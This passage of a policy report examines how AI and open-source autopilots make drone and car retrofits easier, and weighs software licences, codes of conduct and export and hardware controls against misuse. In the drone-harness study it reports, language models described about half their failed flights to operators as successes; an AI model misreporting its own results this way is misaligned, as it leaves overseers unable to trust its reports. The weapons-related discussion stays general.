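AI models can now write much of the software that a retrofit needs. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025), an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, directed several models to produce a ground station for drones, with a live map, missions and a web page that the drone hosts. Burke wrote none of the code and spent about two weeks on the project, whereas successive groups of students had worked for years on similar programs.

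ArduPilot's flight-control firmware, which has about a million lines, is free, so nobody needs to write it again. Whether AI could write firmware on that scale therefore matters little here. Burke judged in mid-2025 that it could not yet do so, but models have improved so much since then that the judgement is out of date.

Integration has changed more. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Anthropic returned to the robot dog with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the commands. Claude took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to complete four tasks that had taken the original team with AI help 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. The connection problem that had taken up four engineers' morning had almost disappeared.

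Claude still failed at the final task. It could walk the robot round behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it could not control the ball well enough to get it there. The robot also came with working balance and gait control, so Claude did not have to write that layer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI makes integration easier on a machine with a working interface, but it provides no evidence about an old car with no motors on its steering column.

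Testing has become partly automatic as well. In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) had a language model write programs for civil drone missions that combined flying with image analysis. The programs, each written in one attempt, succeeded in 17 of 50 simulated runs. In some runs the drone flew through an obstacle, left part of a search area uncovered, or found its target but did not start following it.

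The researchers then added two checks. One examined the code before the flight, and the other compared the simulated flight path with the mission. If either found a fault, the model received a description of it and tried again, up to three times. This raised the total to 44 of 50, or 88%. The code check alone reached 44% and the flight-path check alone reached 56%, which suggests that they caught largely different mistakes.

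A model can do a lot of its own testing, though 6 of the 50 runs failed. The default model was o3-mini, which is old by now, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But the checks took place in a simulator and rely on an accurate description of the world in which the drone will fly, so they leave out a crane that nobody has entered in the description.

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) tests language models that fly a drone directly instead of writing programs for it. The models sent commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point" to ArduPilot and PX4 through an intermediate server that could refuse them. In 1,010 simulated flights, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of the time on six routine missions with ArduPilot, and seven did so with PX4. When one mission also required the drone to hover for roughly the requested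 ten seconds, only one model with ArduPilot and three with PX4 still reached 90%. Language models have no clock, and these ended about half of the hovers before eight seconds.

The models reported 62 of 124 failed flights to the operator as successes. Misleading server messages caused 28 of these errors, and the other 34 came from the models themselves. Someone who tested a drone by asking the AI how the flight went would have missed half the failures. Independent flight records solve this problem, but a beginner has to know that they are necessary.

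The researchers also flew two real quadcopters inside netted cages, with a safety pilot holding a switch that could cut the motors. All ten pairings of aircraft and model provider completed a mission that was new to the models, taking twenty attempts in total.

### Language models at the controls

A more ambitious idea is to replace the autopilot with a general-purpose model, but the results depend heavily on how much of the control the model has to do. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves. The best model completed 5.5% of its kitchen tasks when it sent motion commands directly to a robot arm. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed one every few seconds. They did much better when they only supervised a separate, pretrained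 controller that handled the movement.

Newer models are considerably stronger. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them a simulated humanoid robot and ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice runs, could keep the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

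The average combines very different results across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes in playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. Navigation was the task most like driving a vehicle, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every episode. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

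*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks language models first and second among all systems for controlling robots. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark that uses real robots, the leading model finishes only one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12, so most of the money goes on failed attempts. If progress continued at the pace since September, the model would finish nine in ten within a year, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster forecast rests on less than three months of data, though it would be unwise to rule it out.

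Slow decisions are a larger obstacle for vehicles than for kitchen robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for an earlier OpenAI model on some simulated benchmarks, partly because the simulator pauses while the model computes. On one benchmark, the standard tasks involve 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, the model took 8 seconds to decide to turn off a burner, and the egg burned. A car travelling at 30 m/s would cover 240 metres in those 8 seconds.

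Retrofits partly avoid this problem because the fast layer already exists. ArduPilot keeps a drone level while a slow model decides where it should go next. This probably explains why language models fly routine drone missions fairly well, while the Corolla that Walford describes lurched round its cones. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot, and any device connected to the internet. That seems plausible for machines with a good interface and a good autopilot, which were already the easiest to retrofit.

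### "Any motivated individual or group"

How far Righetti and Boulanin are right depends on what the group wants to do. Very many people can buy a drone and fly it at somebody, as the cases from Mexico to the Sahel show. Sending one along a stored route takes a little more knowledge, and free software provides most of what else is needed. There is much less evidence that groups can get guidance that finds its target reliably and works in large numbers.

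Hamill (2025), in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, writes that it is now "frighteningly easy" for independent actors to make weapons that only states once had. The paper's main example is Operation Spiderweb, which a state security service spent 18 months preparing. The operation is good evidence that a state can do a lot with cheap parts, but weak evidence about what independent actors can do.

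The other successes also had state backing. Ukraine's guidance modules come from companies that have state contracts and can test each version at the front, Russia's Molniya reached mass production with state money, and Iran backed the Houthis.

Comma.ai, a private company without military backing, is the best counterexample. But it needed about ten years and a great deal of driving by its customers to get this far, and its product is now under investigation.

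The need for reliability, which slows legitimate developers most, may hardly slow a person planning a single attack. A car owner needs the system to work on every trip for years, and an army has to justify the cost of each drone, but an attacker may put up with frequent failure and has no intention of meeting a safety standard. The comparison with state programmes therefore gives reason to doubt that small groups could run large, dependable campaigns, but much less reason to doubt that isolated attacks could happen.

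Not every user has to repeat the testing. Once a state or a company has produced a working module, that module is far easier to misuse than the open-source programs inside it. A group without engineers might obtain one from a sympathetic government, a corrupt supplier or a battlefield, and would need very little of the skill that went into making it.

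## Can the spread of the software be controlled?

An armed group that wants a guidance module has to get it from somebody, who could refuse. The open-source programs inside the module are on public websites, and anyone can copy them without asking. The case for controlling the software itself rests on three premises:

1. Published control software lowers the skill someone needs to do harm.
2. Withholding the software would keep it from the people who would do that harm.
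3. The harm avoided would exceed the benefit lost.

The argument can hold for one program but not another. ArduPilot has been public for 17 years, but a finished package that let any small drone recognise and follow a target would be new to most of its users.

### How much skill the code replaces

The claim about skill is largely true of flying. A beginner who loads ArduPilot gets a position estimator, control loops and failsafes that took specialists years to write. Righetti and Boulanin think it is equally easy to foresee people using open vision-based navigation software for surveillance and drone strikes.

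Yet open code contributed little to some well-known attacks. Islamic State fighters at Mosul often flew consumer quadcopters by hand, and the manufacturer's closed software kept those aircraft level, so hiding ArduPilot's code would not have made them harder to fly.

With cars, the more likely harm is an accident. Because openpilot's code is public, a volunteer can change how a car steers and share the modified version, known as a fork, with strangers. The car in the Louisiana crash appears to have been running a fork. Few of these volunteers could write a driving system from scratch, so the claim about skill applies to them too, although they intend no harm.

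### Copies and substitutes

The argument for controlling today's autopilots fails because withholding them would not work. Anyone who copies ArduPilot's code repository normally gets its full history, so a great many people have everything the project has released. ArduPilot's licence, version 3 of the GPL, gives users irrevocable rights as long as they keep to its conditions, so they could still legally use, change and share existing copies if the developers stopped publishing.

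The US government has tried to remove files from the internet before. In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol. Forbes reported that people had downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days. The group complied, but copies stayed available on file-sharing sites.

Even if ArduPilot were successfully recalled, drone builders could still use PX4 or INAV, and a state could hire engineers to write its own software. Martina (2026) reports in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that the Chinese company Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that American military money had helped to produce, so withholding control software from Unitree now would come too late.

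Withholding the software would most affect small groups without engineers. An abandoned program becomes outdated because nobody adds support for new circuit boards or fixes its flaws. But this happens slowly, forks can delay it, and coding agents increasingly do the work these groups lack the staff to do. A ban would affect universities and companies much sooner, because they obey the law.

### What the public would lose

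The same survey mission can map a field for a farmer or a flooded village for rescuers. In a thread on ArduPilot's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer writes that the team fully supports search-and-rescue equipment and that the line between such equipment and weapons can be thin. Another contributor had always "cringed a bit" at the software's support for dropping bags of flour or fruit in competitions, because the calculation for dropping a weapon is the same. Removing that function would also take it away from anyone using it to drop a lifebelt to a swimmer.

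Researchers also benefit, and safety reviewers rely on the same access. The ArduPilot project tells universities that full source code and flight logs let other people inspect, reproduce and publish results. Liang and colleagues needed the source code of PX4 and ArduPilot to find the flaws they reported, and Gao and colleagues could test openpilot's driving model because comma.ai had released it. If comma.ai closed its code, there would be fewer forks and one company would answer for each device, but outsiders would find it much harder to check the company's work.

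Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-technology body OpenUK, told Hamill that trying to stop the use of open source because of drone attacks would be like banning knives after a stabbing. She also cited the trillions of dollars that open-source software is said to generate, and drones that carry blood between London hospitals. The trillions come from all open-source software, most of which has nothing to do with vehicles, and it is unclear whether the hospital drones run any. The knife comparison suits ArduPilot, which has many ordinary uses, but it is a poor fit for a tested package whose main use is hitting targets.

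Some invented numbers show how the weighing works. A free program has 100,000 lawful users, each of whom would lose $50 a year without it, or $5 million in total. It also has 20 harmful users, each of whom would do $1 million of damage with its help, or $20 million in total. Control is worthwhile if it stops more than this share of the harm:

break-even share = benefit lost ÷ harm at stake = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

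So control would have to stop more than five of the 20. With copies everywhere and several substitutes, it might stop one.

A new specialised package might have only 500 lawful users, who would lose $2,000 each, or $1 million in total. With the same 20 harmful users, the break-even share falls to 5%, and stopping two of them would be enough. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real autopilot, but the example shows why the number of lawful users matters as much as the danger.

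### Capabilities that nobody has published yet

Supporters of control can accept all of this about ArduPilot and still argue, with good reason, that what matters is the next capability and how ready-made it is when it appears. Before a program's first release, outsiders have no copies, rivals may need months or years to match it, and few lawful users depend on it. The objections about copies and lost benefits are therefore weakest just before that release.

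The reply has limits, because most of the parts needed for terminal guidance are already public. Ukrainian developers mainly contribute by making those parts work together and testing them in the field, and a ready-made package would give the results to people who could not have done that work themselves.

Civil users want some of the same abilities. A drone that lands on a moving ship or keeps a lost hiker in view has to steer by its camera images.

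The most capable military packages are closed-source, so they are currently probably more likely to spread through capture, theft or sale than through publication.

### Staged, restricted and reduced releases

Righetti and Boulanin treat openness as a continuum, with options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One option is a staged release, in which developers publish a little at a time and watch for misuse before publishing more. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing a small version in February and the full one in November.

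A staged release needs an organisation that finishes its work in private. Comma.ai trains its driving models before it publishes them, so it could hold one back. ArduPilot's volunteers write their code in a public repository, where each change is visible at once, so they would first have to reorganise the whole project. Staging also only gives developers time, which is useful if they can observe misuse and act on it, but attackers have no reason to report what they do.

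With restricted access, developers release the code only to people who identify themselves and state what they want it for. Righetti and Boulanin point out that companies that make synthetic DNA already screen customers in this way. But a DNA company ships a physical product and can check every order, whereas a single approved person can pass a program on to people who were never checked. The GPL also gives every recipient the right to share the program, so developers who want to restrict access effectively need a different licence.

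A reduced version of the software leaves out the riskier functions. Its recognition network, for example, could be trained to recognise crops, boats and people in distress but not military vehicles. Gao and colleagues reworked openpilot's model quickly and with few resources, which suggests that retraining weakens this protection considerably. Someone could probably extend a reduced recognition network with similar effort, though they would also have to find and label suitable images.

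Developers can also add technical safeguards such as no-fly zones. ArduPilot's team discussed them in late November 2017 and guessed they would take a couple of weeks to build, according to meeting notes posted by Craig Elder. Such safeguards prevent many mistakes, but anyone with the source code can remove them.

### Why an open-source licence cannot forbid weapons

Programmers who dislike what others do with their code often ask for a licence that bans its use in weapons. They can write one, but it will not be an open-source licence. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition, says an open-source licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The rule was mainly meant to stop licences from excluding commercial users, but it also protects arms makers. A separate criterion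 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, so an open-source licence cannot exclude armies either.

ArduPilot is also difficult to restrict because its licence, version 3 of the GPL, lets recipients remove extra restrictions attached to the program. To change the licence, the project would need the consent of everyone who holds copyright in the code, or would have to rewrite their parts. Older versions would keep the old terms.

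Brock told Hamill that the open-source community and its licences make no judgement on who uses software or for what, and leave that to lawmakers. Some open-source developers are less comfortable with this. Open Robotics led the development of the robotics framework ROS. Its *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) says that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit the use of its technology in weapons. Open Robotics instead refuses to give weapon builders its expertise or labour, but a military version of ROS exists.

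A licence outside the open-source definition can forbid use in weapons, but somebody has to enforce it. Meta's terms for its Llama language models barred military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers linked to the army had built a military tool on one of them. Meta called the use unauthorised, and days later it allowed US defence agencies to use the models. Such a licence does very little against a foreign army, but it is an obstacle for a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, which is perhaps reason enough to write one.

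### ArduPilot's code of conduct

ArduPilot's developers could not restrict users, so they restricted themselves. They discussed a code of conduct at a meeting in November 2017, for about 35 minutes judging by the notes, with at most 22 people on the call. They considered barring members of the development team from working on weaponised or crewed aircraft, even in their own consulting jobs. In the only objection in the notes, someone asked how ArduPilot could ever improve on crewed aircraft if nobody was allowed to work on them.

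ArduPilot's development team voted for a code of conduct, which ArduPilot (2018) published on 2 January. Developers accept it by joining the team. They pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use ArduPilot, and to try to understand the purpose of their work if they have reason to suspect it is for a weapon. They must also not knowingly help with projects in which the software controls human lives, a rule that stood despite an objection about crewed aircraft.

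The ban covers more than writing software. The code of conduct lists designing, testing or using weaponised systems that run ArduPilot among its examples of unacceptable behaviour by contributors. Most of the code of conduct applies only when someone is working in the project's spaces or representing it, but the rules on weapons and crewed vehicles apply at all times. They make no exception for national defence, so a Ukrainian contributor who flew an armed ArduPilot drone against an invading army would be in breach if the rules were taken literally.

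Maintainers can reject contributions and ban people, but they have no power over someone who downloads the program and never contacts them. Their code of conduct covers only what developers do "knowingly", so a developer may still fix a bug that also affects weapons. The code of conduct keeps features designed for weapons out of the main version and denies weapon builders expert help. That has some value because integration and testing are still hard, but an army can pay its own experts.

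The project has since extended the rule to AI coding assistants. Its instructions for them, in a copy hosted on the site CoCalc, prohibit generating code that supports weaponisation, and ArduPilot holds whoever submits the code fully responsible for it. Coding agents commonly read such files before they start work, so the prohibition may also affect people who modify a private copy of the software and have never read the code of conduct. How often an assistant has refused on these grounds is unknown.

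ArduPilot's founders seemed mostly astonished when Ukraine used the software in Operation Spiderweb. Jason Short, one of them, wrote, "I just wanted to make flying robots." He also thought the attack had taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers, far above any outside estimate. Chris Anderson, in a comment quoted by 404 Media, recalled launching the project from a basement 18 years earlier and added, "Crazy". Neither condemned the attack in these remarks.

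The maintainers had faced the question for longer. In the forum thread, a developer calls military use regrettable but writes that the team can do little beyond refusing support and publicity, and that ArduPilot is already used as a weapon in numerous conflicts. Users disagree. One praises an armed drone that runs ArduPilot for helping to defend civilians, while another wants the thread closed before it becomes a catalogue of ways to use the software as a weapon.

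### Boston Dynamics and the advantage of selling a machine

Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, has a similar rule and much stronger means of enforcing it. It forbids customers to use its robots as weapons, to enable weapons, or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. It also asks prospective buyers how they intend to use the robot. According to an Associated Press report on NDTV, it once refused someone who wanted Spot for a haunted house.

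The rule is part of a contract. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), a buyer accepts the terms by placing an order or paying. If a buyer breaks them, the company can cancel the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the robot's licence, and without a licence the robot eventually stops working. The company also sells the ability to program individual joints under a separate research licence, so access to that feature is restricted in practice. ArduPilot's developers, by contrast, have no contract with their users and no list of them.

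In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other organisations, including Open Robotics and Unitree, promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or support others who do, and to review customers' plans "when possible" (reproduced in Axios, *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022). The letter exempts existing technologies that states use for defence and law enforcement, which makes it more lenient than ArduPilot's code of conduct. Boston Dynamics itself supports police and military work such as inspecting unexploded bombs.

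A promise by six organisations not to weaponise their robots does not bind other suppliers. Military Times' *Robotics companies don’t want robots weaponized. Will anyone listen?* (2022) reports that Ghost Robotics had shown a robot dog with a rifle on its back at an army conference the year before. Still, a buyer whom Boston Dynamics refuses has to find another supplier and learn to use another machine, which is more trouble than downloading a program.

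Holybro's *Code of Conduct* bars sales of its flight controllers for military drones of any kind and requires customers to acknowledge its embargo on countries such as Russia and Iran before they buy. But once a flight controller has shipped, the owner can get free software for it elsewhere, so Holybro can withhold little from a buyer who lied.

### Screening what researchers publish

Biologists already accept some screening. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv check submissions for material that could endanger biosecurity or health, and Righetti and Boulanin observe that roboticists have nothing comparable. Editors can also ask for cuts. Drug discovery researchers left out problematic details when they reported in 2022 that their AI software could design toxic molecules.

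Screening would suit a few robotics papers, but the difficult cases are likely to be useful papers. The paper by Liang and colleagues helps maintainers repair autopilots, but it also shows everyone else where the autopilots fail. A screener could reasonably ask whether the maintainers had time to fix the faults before publication, as security researchers usually allow, and then approve the paper.

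Most of the risk is also outside journals and preprint servers, because code and trained networks are usually on hosting sites, where anyone can post without an editor's approval.

### Export law stops at publication

Governments control software exports mainly by requiring a licence to send listed items abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover civil goods and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civil and military uses. With few exceptions, the regulations do not cover published software, meaning software that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. A firm that may need a licence to sell a listed navigation program to one foreign customer would generally need none to put the same program on a public website, where that customer could download it.

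The exemption protects research and free speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the US constitution's guarantee of free speech covers source code, so a law that required a licence to publish an autopilot would face a serious challenge. The exemption does not cover software specially designed for weapons, which comes under separate State Department rules, and the department has treated posting controlled technical data online as an export.

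Since 2020 the Commerce Department has also controlled files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun's frame or receiver, even when they are freely available online. Plans that still need a lot of work remain exempt. Congress or the department could try a similar distinction for guidance software, but defining "ready" would be much harder for a program that has to work with many different drones.

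Other countries mostly follow the dual-use lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes Russia but not China. The lists cover some longer-endurance drones and software specially designed for developing them. A general note excludes software in the public domain, meaning software available without restrictions on sharing it further. Ordinary copyright conditions do not count as restrictions. The European Union's dual-use regulation has the same exclusion, so ArduPilot and PX4 are outside both sets of controls.

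The exemption gives researchers an awkward incentive to publish everything. A researcher who releases listed software only to approved people, on condition that they do not share it, has restricted its dissemination and may lose the exemption. That researcher may then need export licences for foreign colleagues, which would not be needed if everything were published.

China proposed a different arrangement on 16 October 2026, a draft that would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

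The word "already" matters because a first release of a listed technology would apparently still need a licence under the Chinese draft, although a simpler one. Under the American rule, publishing a program removes it from control. The draft therefore comes closer to controlling new capabilities, while leaving existing copies alone. It may have little effect on autopilots, since the list concerns AI and a program like PX4 consists mostly of conventional control loops. A neural network that guides a drone to an object is more likely to be covered, depending on the final wording.

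### Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap

Righetti and Boulanin think that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging, and they want a change of culture more than new regulation. Their roadmap consists of education, rewards for assessing risk, moderation of high-risk material, and red lines.

One proposal is to teach the risks of misuse inside core robotics courses, because separate ethics classes can seem unrelated to engineering. A university could do this without anyone's permission, and the main benefit would be getting students to consider misuse before they publish. It would change nothing for people who already know the risks. ArduPilot's developers have argued about weapons since at least 2017, and knowing more would not have let them control what users do with the software.

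Funders could make risk assessment a condition of research funding, and journals and conferences could require it for high-risk applications. Professional bodies could supply checklists and give awards at little cost. These measures would reach university laboratories but mostly miss volunteers and companies, who write much of the software that matters for retrofits.

Moderation is the part of the proposal that could most directly affect the next capability. The community would sort work into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk, on the model of biosafety levels, and screen or restrict access accordingly. Righetti and Boulanin want the community to write clear rules itself, because they worry that laboratories, companies or governments could use the system as a pretext for closing their research. Even with good rules, restricting access delays the spread of a package only while no equivalent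 is freely available elsewhere, and the people in charge would have to judge case by case whether one is.

The same part includes a less contentious proposal to systematically record real cases of misuse, with the technology, place and application. This may be the most valuable item in the roadmap, because a good record would show whether armed groups often use open autopilots and would let people use data to debate the premises.

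Righetti and Boulanin suggest that developers enforce red lines by writing acceptable-use terms and then cutting off, refusing updates to, suing or blacklisting anyone who breaks them. Such terms could apply worldwide without waiting for treaties, although they concede that the terms may not be a robust legal basis for holding anyone to account. Agreeing on the red lines will also be hard. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and remain divided, though they agreed on some general principles in 2019. Roboticists would have to choose between a rule without exceptions, like ArduPilot's, and one that leaves states' existing defence technology alone, like that in the six organisations' letter. Whichever they chose, the penalties would matter to a company that needs updates and customers but would have little effect on an armed group that already has a copy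 of the program.

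## Controls on hardware, vehicles and use

A group that has downloaded ArduPilot still needs a circuit board, motors, a battery and perhaps a camera and a fast computer. Governments can try to control this hardware instead of the code. Nobody can copy a motor for free, every shipment has to cross a border, and the maker of a car or drone can build limits into it.

### What makes a part a chokepoint

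A chokepoint is a needed input that has few suppliers and poor substitutes, and whose movement authorities can observe. A control works well only if the input meets all three conditions. If there are many suppliers, a buyer refused by one can go to another, and if there are good substitutes, the buyer can use one of those instead. If nobody can see where the input goes, an honest supplier may unknowingly sell to the wrong person.

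| Input | Few suppliers | Poor substitutes | Observable movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI computers | Yes, Nvidia leads | Partly | No |
| Flight controllers | No | No | No |
| Motors and batteries | Many firms, but mostly in one country | Yes, at the same price | Partly |
| Finished kits for cars | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Finished guidance modules | Yes | Yes, for groups without engineers | Until they reach a battlefield |
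| Explosives | Yes, for military types | Yes | Yes in peacetime, much less in war |

Small AI computers seem the best candidate on the first two tests but do poorly on the third. Nvidia's are the best known among developers, although several Chinese companies also sell processors that can run a recognition network. But students, factories and robot makers buy the same product, and a bare module is smaller than a credit card, so a thousand would fit in a suitcase.

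Flight controllers fail all three tests. Several companies build Pixhawk boards, and the processors on them also run household appliances.

Hundreds of firms make small motors and batteries, so no company controls the supply. But the Chinese government can restrict it, because most of these firms are in China, which also makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. American drone makers still depend on Chinese motors, batteries, radios, sensors and cameras (McNabb, 2026, *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*).

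Finished products are better suited to controls than parts are. Comma.ai sells its own kits and can see many of them when they are online, though an enthusiast can run openpilot on a phone instead. A few companies make tested guidance modules for drones, mostly under military contracts, and a group without engineers has no good substitute for them. This is a strong reason to control the modules more strictly than the cameras and computers inside them.

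Controlling explosives is attractive because it leaves surveyors and hobbyists free to use autonomy. States already license the makers and users of explosives, and European Union law restricts public sales of some chemicals used to make explosives at home and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. These rules are much less effective where a war has left shells behind, and Islamic State made its own munitions in large quantities when it held Mosul.

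### Western parts in Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators take apart the drones and missiles that Russia fires and publish lists of the parts. DroneXL counts four types of Russian weapon with the same Nvidia computer module: a version of the Shahed long-range drone, a cruise missile, the V2U drone, and the Molniya, the type of drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. The V2U carried the module on a Chinese-made board.

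The production date of the module in the missile matters more than the number of weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence dates the module to March 2025, three years after the United States and its allies sharply restricted electronics exports to Russia, so it cannot have come from a pre-war stockpile. It was in a finished missile within 17 months.

The trade also includes sensors. Katola (2026) reported in October that Ukrainian intelligence had found an American navigation sensor in Russia's new jet-powered drone, the Geran-4. The sensor corrects for gyroscope drift, the gradual build-up of error that makes it hard to navigate without satellites. In January, DroneXL had reported Texas Instruments and European parts in another jet-powered model, the Geran-5.

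Ukraine has an interest in publicising such finds, but part numbers are easy to check, and Nvidia has confirmed the type of computer in two of the recovered drones. Tracing the parts shows that some reached Russia, but not how many it gets or what it pays. The finds also do not prove that the sanctions had no effect, because a shortage of parts may have prevented Russia from building more drones.

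Higher prices are the likeliest effect, and their importance depends on the rest of the drone. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 without its computer, the computer normally costs $250, and smuggling doubles that. The total rises from $1,250 to $1,500, or 20%. An army would probably pay. If the same computer went into a $300 drone, the increase would be 45%, and the army might fit fewer of them. (These prices are invented.)

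Manufacturers, including Nvidia, mostly respond that they do not sell to Russia, which is probably true. But a chipmaker usually knows only the first buyer and perhaps the second, while Russian buyers use resellers further down the chain, often in China or Hong Kong. In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee criticised four American chipmakers, including Texas Instruments, for weak checks on their distributors. Since March 2024, European Union exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to forbid their customers by contract to re-export them to Russia. The clause gives established distributors a reason to be careful, but it does little to deter trading companies that exist for only a few months.

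### China's export controls

China could do more than any other government to restrict the supply of parts for small drones. It limited exports of long-range drones in 2023, and in 2024 it added controls on infrared cameras, targeting lasers and precise motion sensors while lifting temporary restrictions on some civilian drones. These steps did not end Chinese supplies to the war in Ukraine. In April 2024, after the first restrictions, US officials said Chinese sales to Russia had surged (Fortune, 2024).

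China's current rules date from 19 October 2026 and took effect on 18 November. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) lists autopilots specially designed for unmanned aircraft among the items that need an export licence. The rules also cover software and technologies that meet certain thresholds, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026).

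For whole aircraft, the main threshold is endurance. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, gives the details in the state-owned Global Times:

- Drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more need a licence.
- Those that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours, and can take off and stay stable in gusts of 25 knots (46.3 km/h), go through a simpler procedure. The exporter files information before each shipment and receives a certificate.
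- The rules also cover certain engines, drones with spray tanks of more than 80 litres, and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft.

The 30-minute and 25-knot limits match those on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, although China is not a member. Most small FPV attack drones fly for well under half an hour, so the endurance rules do not cover the aircraft that Ukraine and Russia use most. However, if China applied the autopilot entry strictly to ordinary flight controllers, it would affect workshops in both countries. Officials have wide discretion in interpreting "specially designed", and the ministry says it will approve applications that meet the requirements.

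China has also used drone parts in its trade dispute with the United States. In June 2026 it put ten American entities on its export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). From 5 August, listed drones and parts going to the United States face strict case-by-case review (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.*, 2026). At the same time, Beijing demanded that Washington drop its own measures and banned the American firm Compliance Testing from doing business in China over its work with the US communications regulator (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). McNabb expects slower deliveries rather than shortages.

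A government that uses a control for bargaining may lift it when the bargaining ends. The control also affects American manufacturers first, rather than the armed groups that worry Righetti and Boulanin.

### American limits on foreign drones

The United States has been tightening rules on drones coming in while relaxing rules on drones going out.

The United States relies on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to control imports, because most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone may import or sell them. The FCC refuses new authorisations to anything on its Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. In December 2025 it barred new models of foreign drones, then exempted some drones and components from outside China. It has since extended those exemptions to January 2028, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US tentatively decides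 to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026). Models that already had authorisation can stay on sale, and a producer can apply for "Conditional Approval", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes a shift from listing particular suppliers to listing whole categories of foreign technology.

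Two proposals from July 2026 would go further. One would stop imports and sales of equipment from nine companies, including the farm-drone maker XAG, even where the FCC had already authorised it. Owners could keep flying the drones they have, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). The other would ban imports of some foreign "military-grade" drones, including swarming models and those with infrared cameras. According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US*, it could also cover drones with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, and the swarms in drone light shows. Surveyors use lidar, and search teams use infrared cameras to find missing people at night.

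In February, DJI, which sells more than half of the commercial drones in the United States, challenged the FCC's December ban in court. The FCC cited national security and vulnerable supply chains. Even if those concerns are sound, the ban does little to limit retrofits, because drones people already own can still run new software and American-made boards run ArduPilot as well as Chinese ones do.

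Meanwhile, the Commerce Department has made some exports easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* lets companies send civil drones that fly for less than an hour to most Wassenaar members without a licence, on the ground that buyers can easily get such drones elsewhere. The department thus concluded that small drones fail the substitutes test. According to the law firm Steptoe, the changes took effect on 13 August 2026.

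### Cars that check who is giving the orders

Carmakers can prevent retrofits more thoroughly than customs controls can, by authenticating the messages sent between a car's computers. On an ordinary CAN network, a steering unit acts on any correctly formatted message, whichever device sent it. With message authentication, the car's computers share a secret key. The sender uses the key, the content of the message and a running counter to compute a short code, which it attaches to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. The counter prevents someone from recording a valid message and resending it later. With a 24-bit code, a random guess is right about once in 17 million attempts.

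Carmakers have good reasons to do this. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep through its internet connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Thieves have since stolen cars by sending false messages on their internal networks. United Nations cybersecurity rules, which have covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, also push manufacturers to do this.

Blocking retrofits is a side effect of vehicle security checks. A steering unit that rejects a thief's message also rejects comma.ai's, as happened with the Toyota Sienna. The check applies equally to official openpilot, a well-tested fork and a reckless one.

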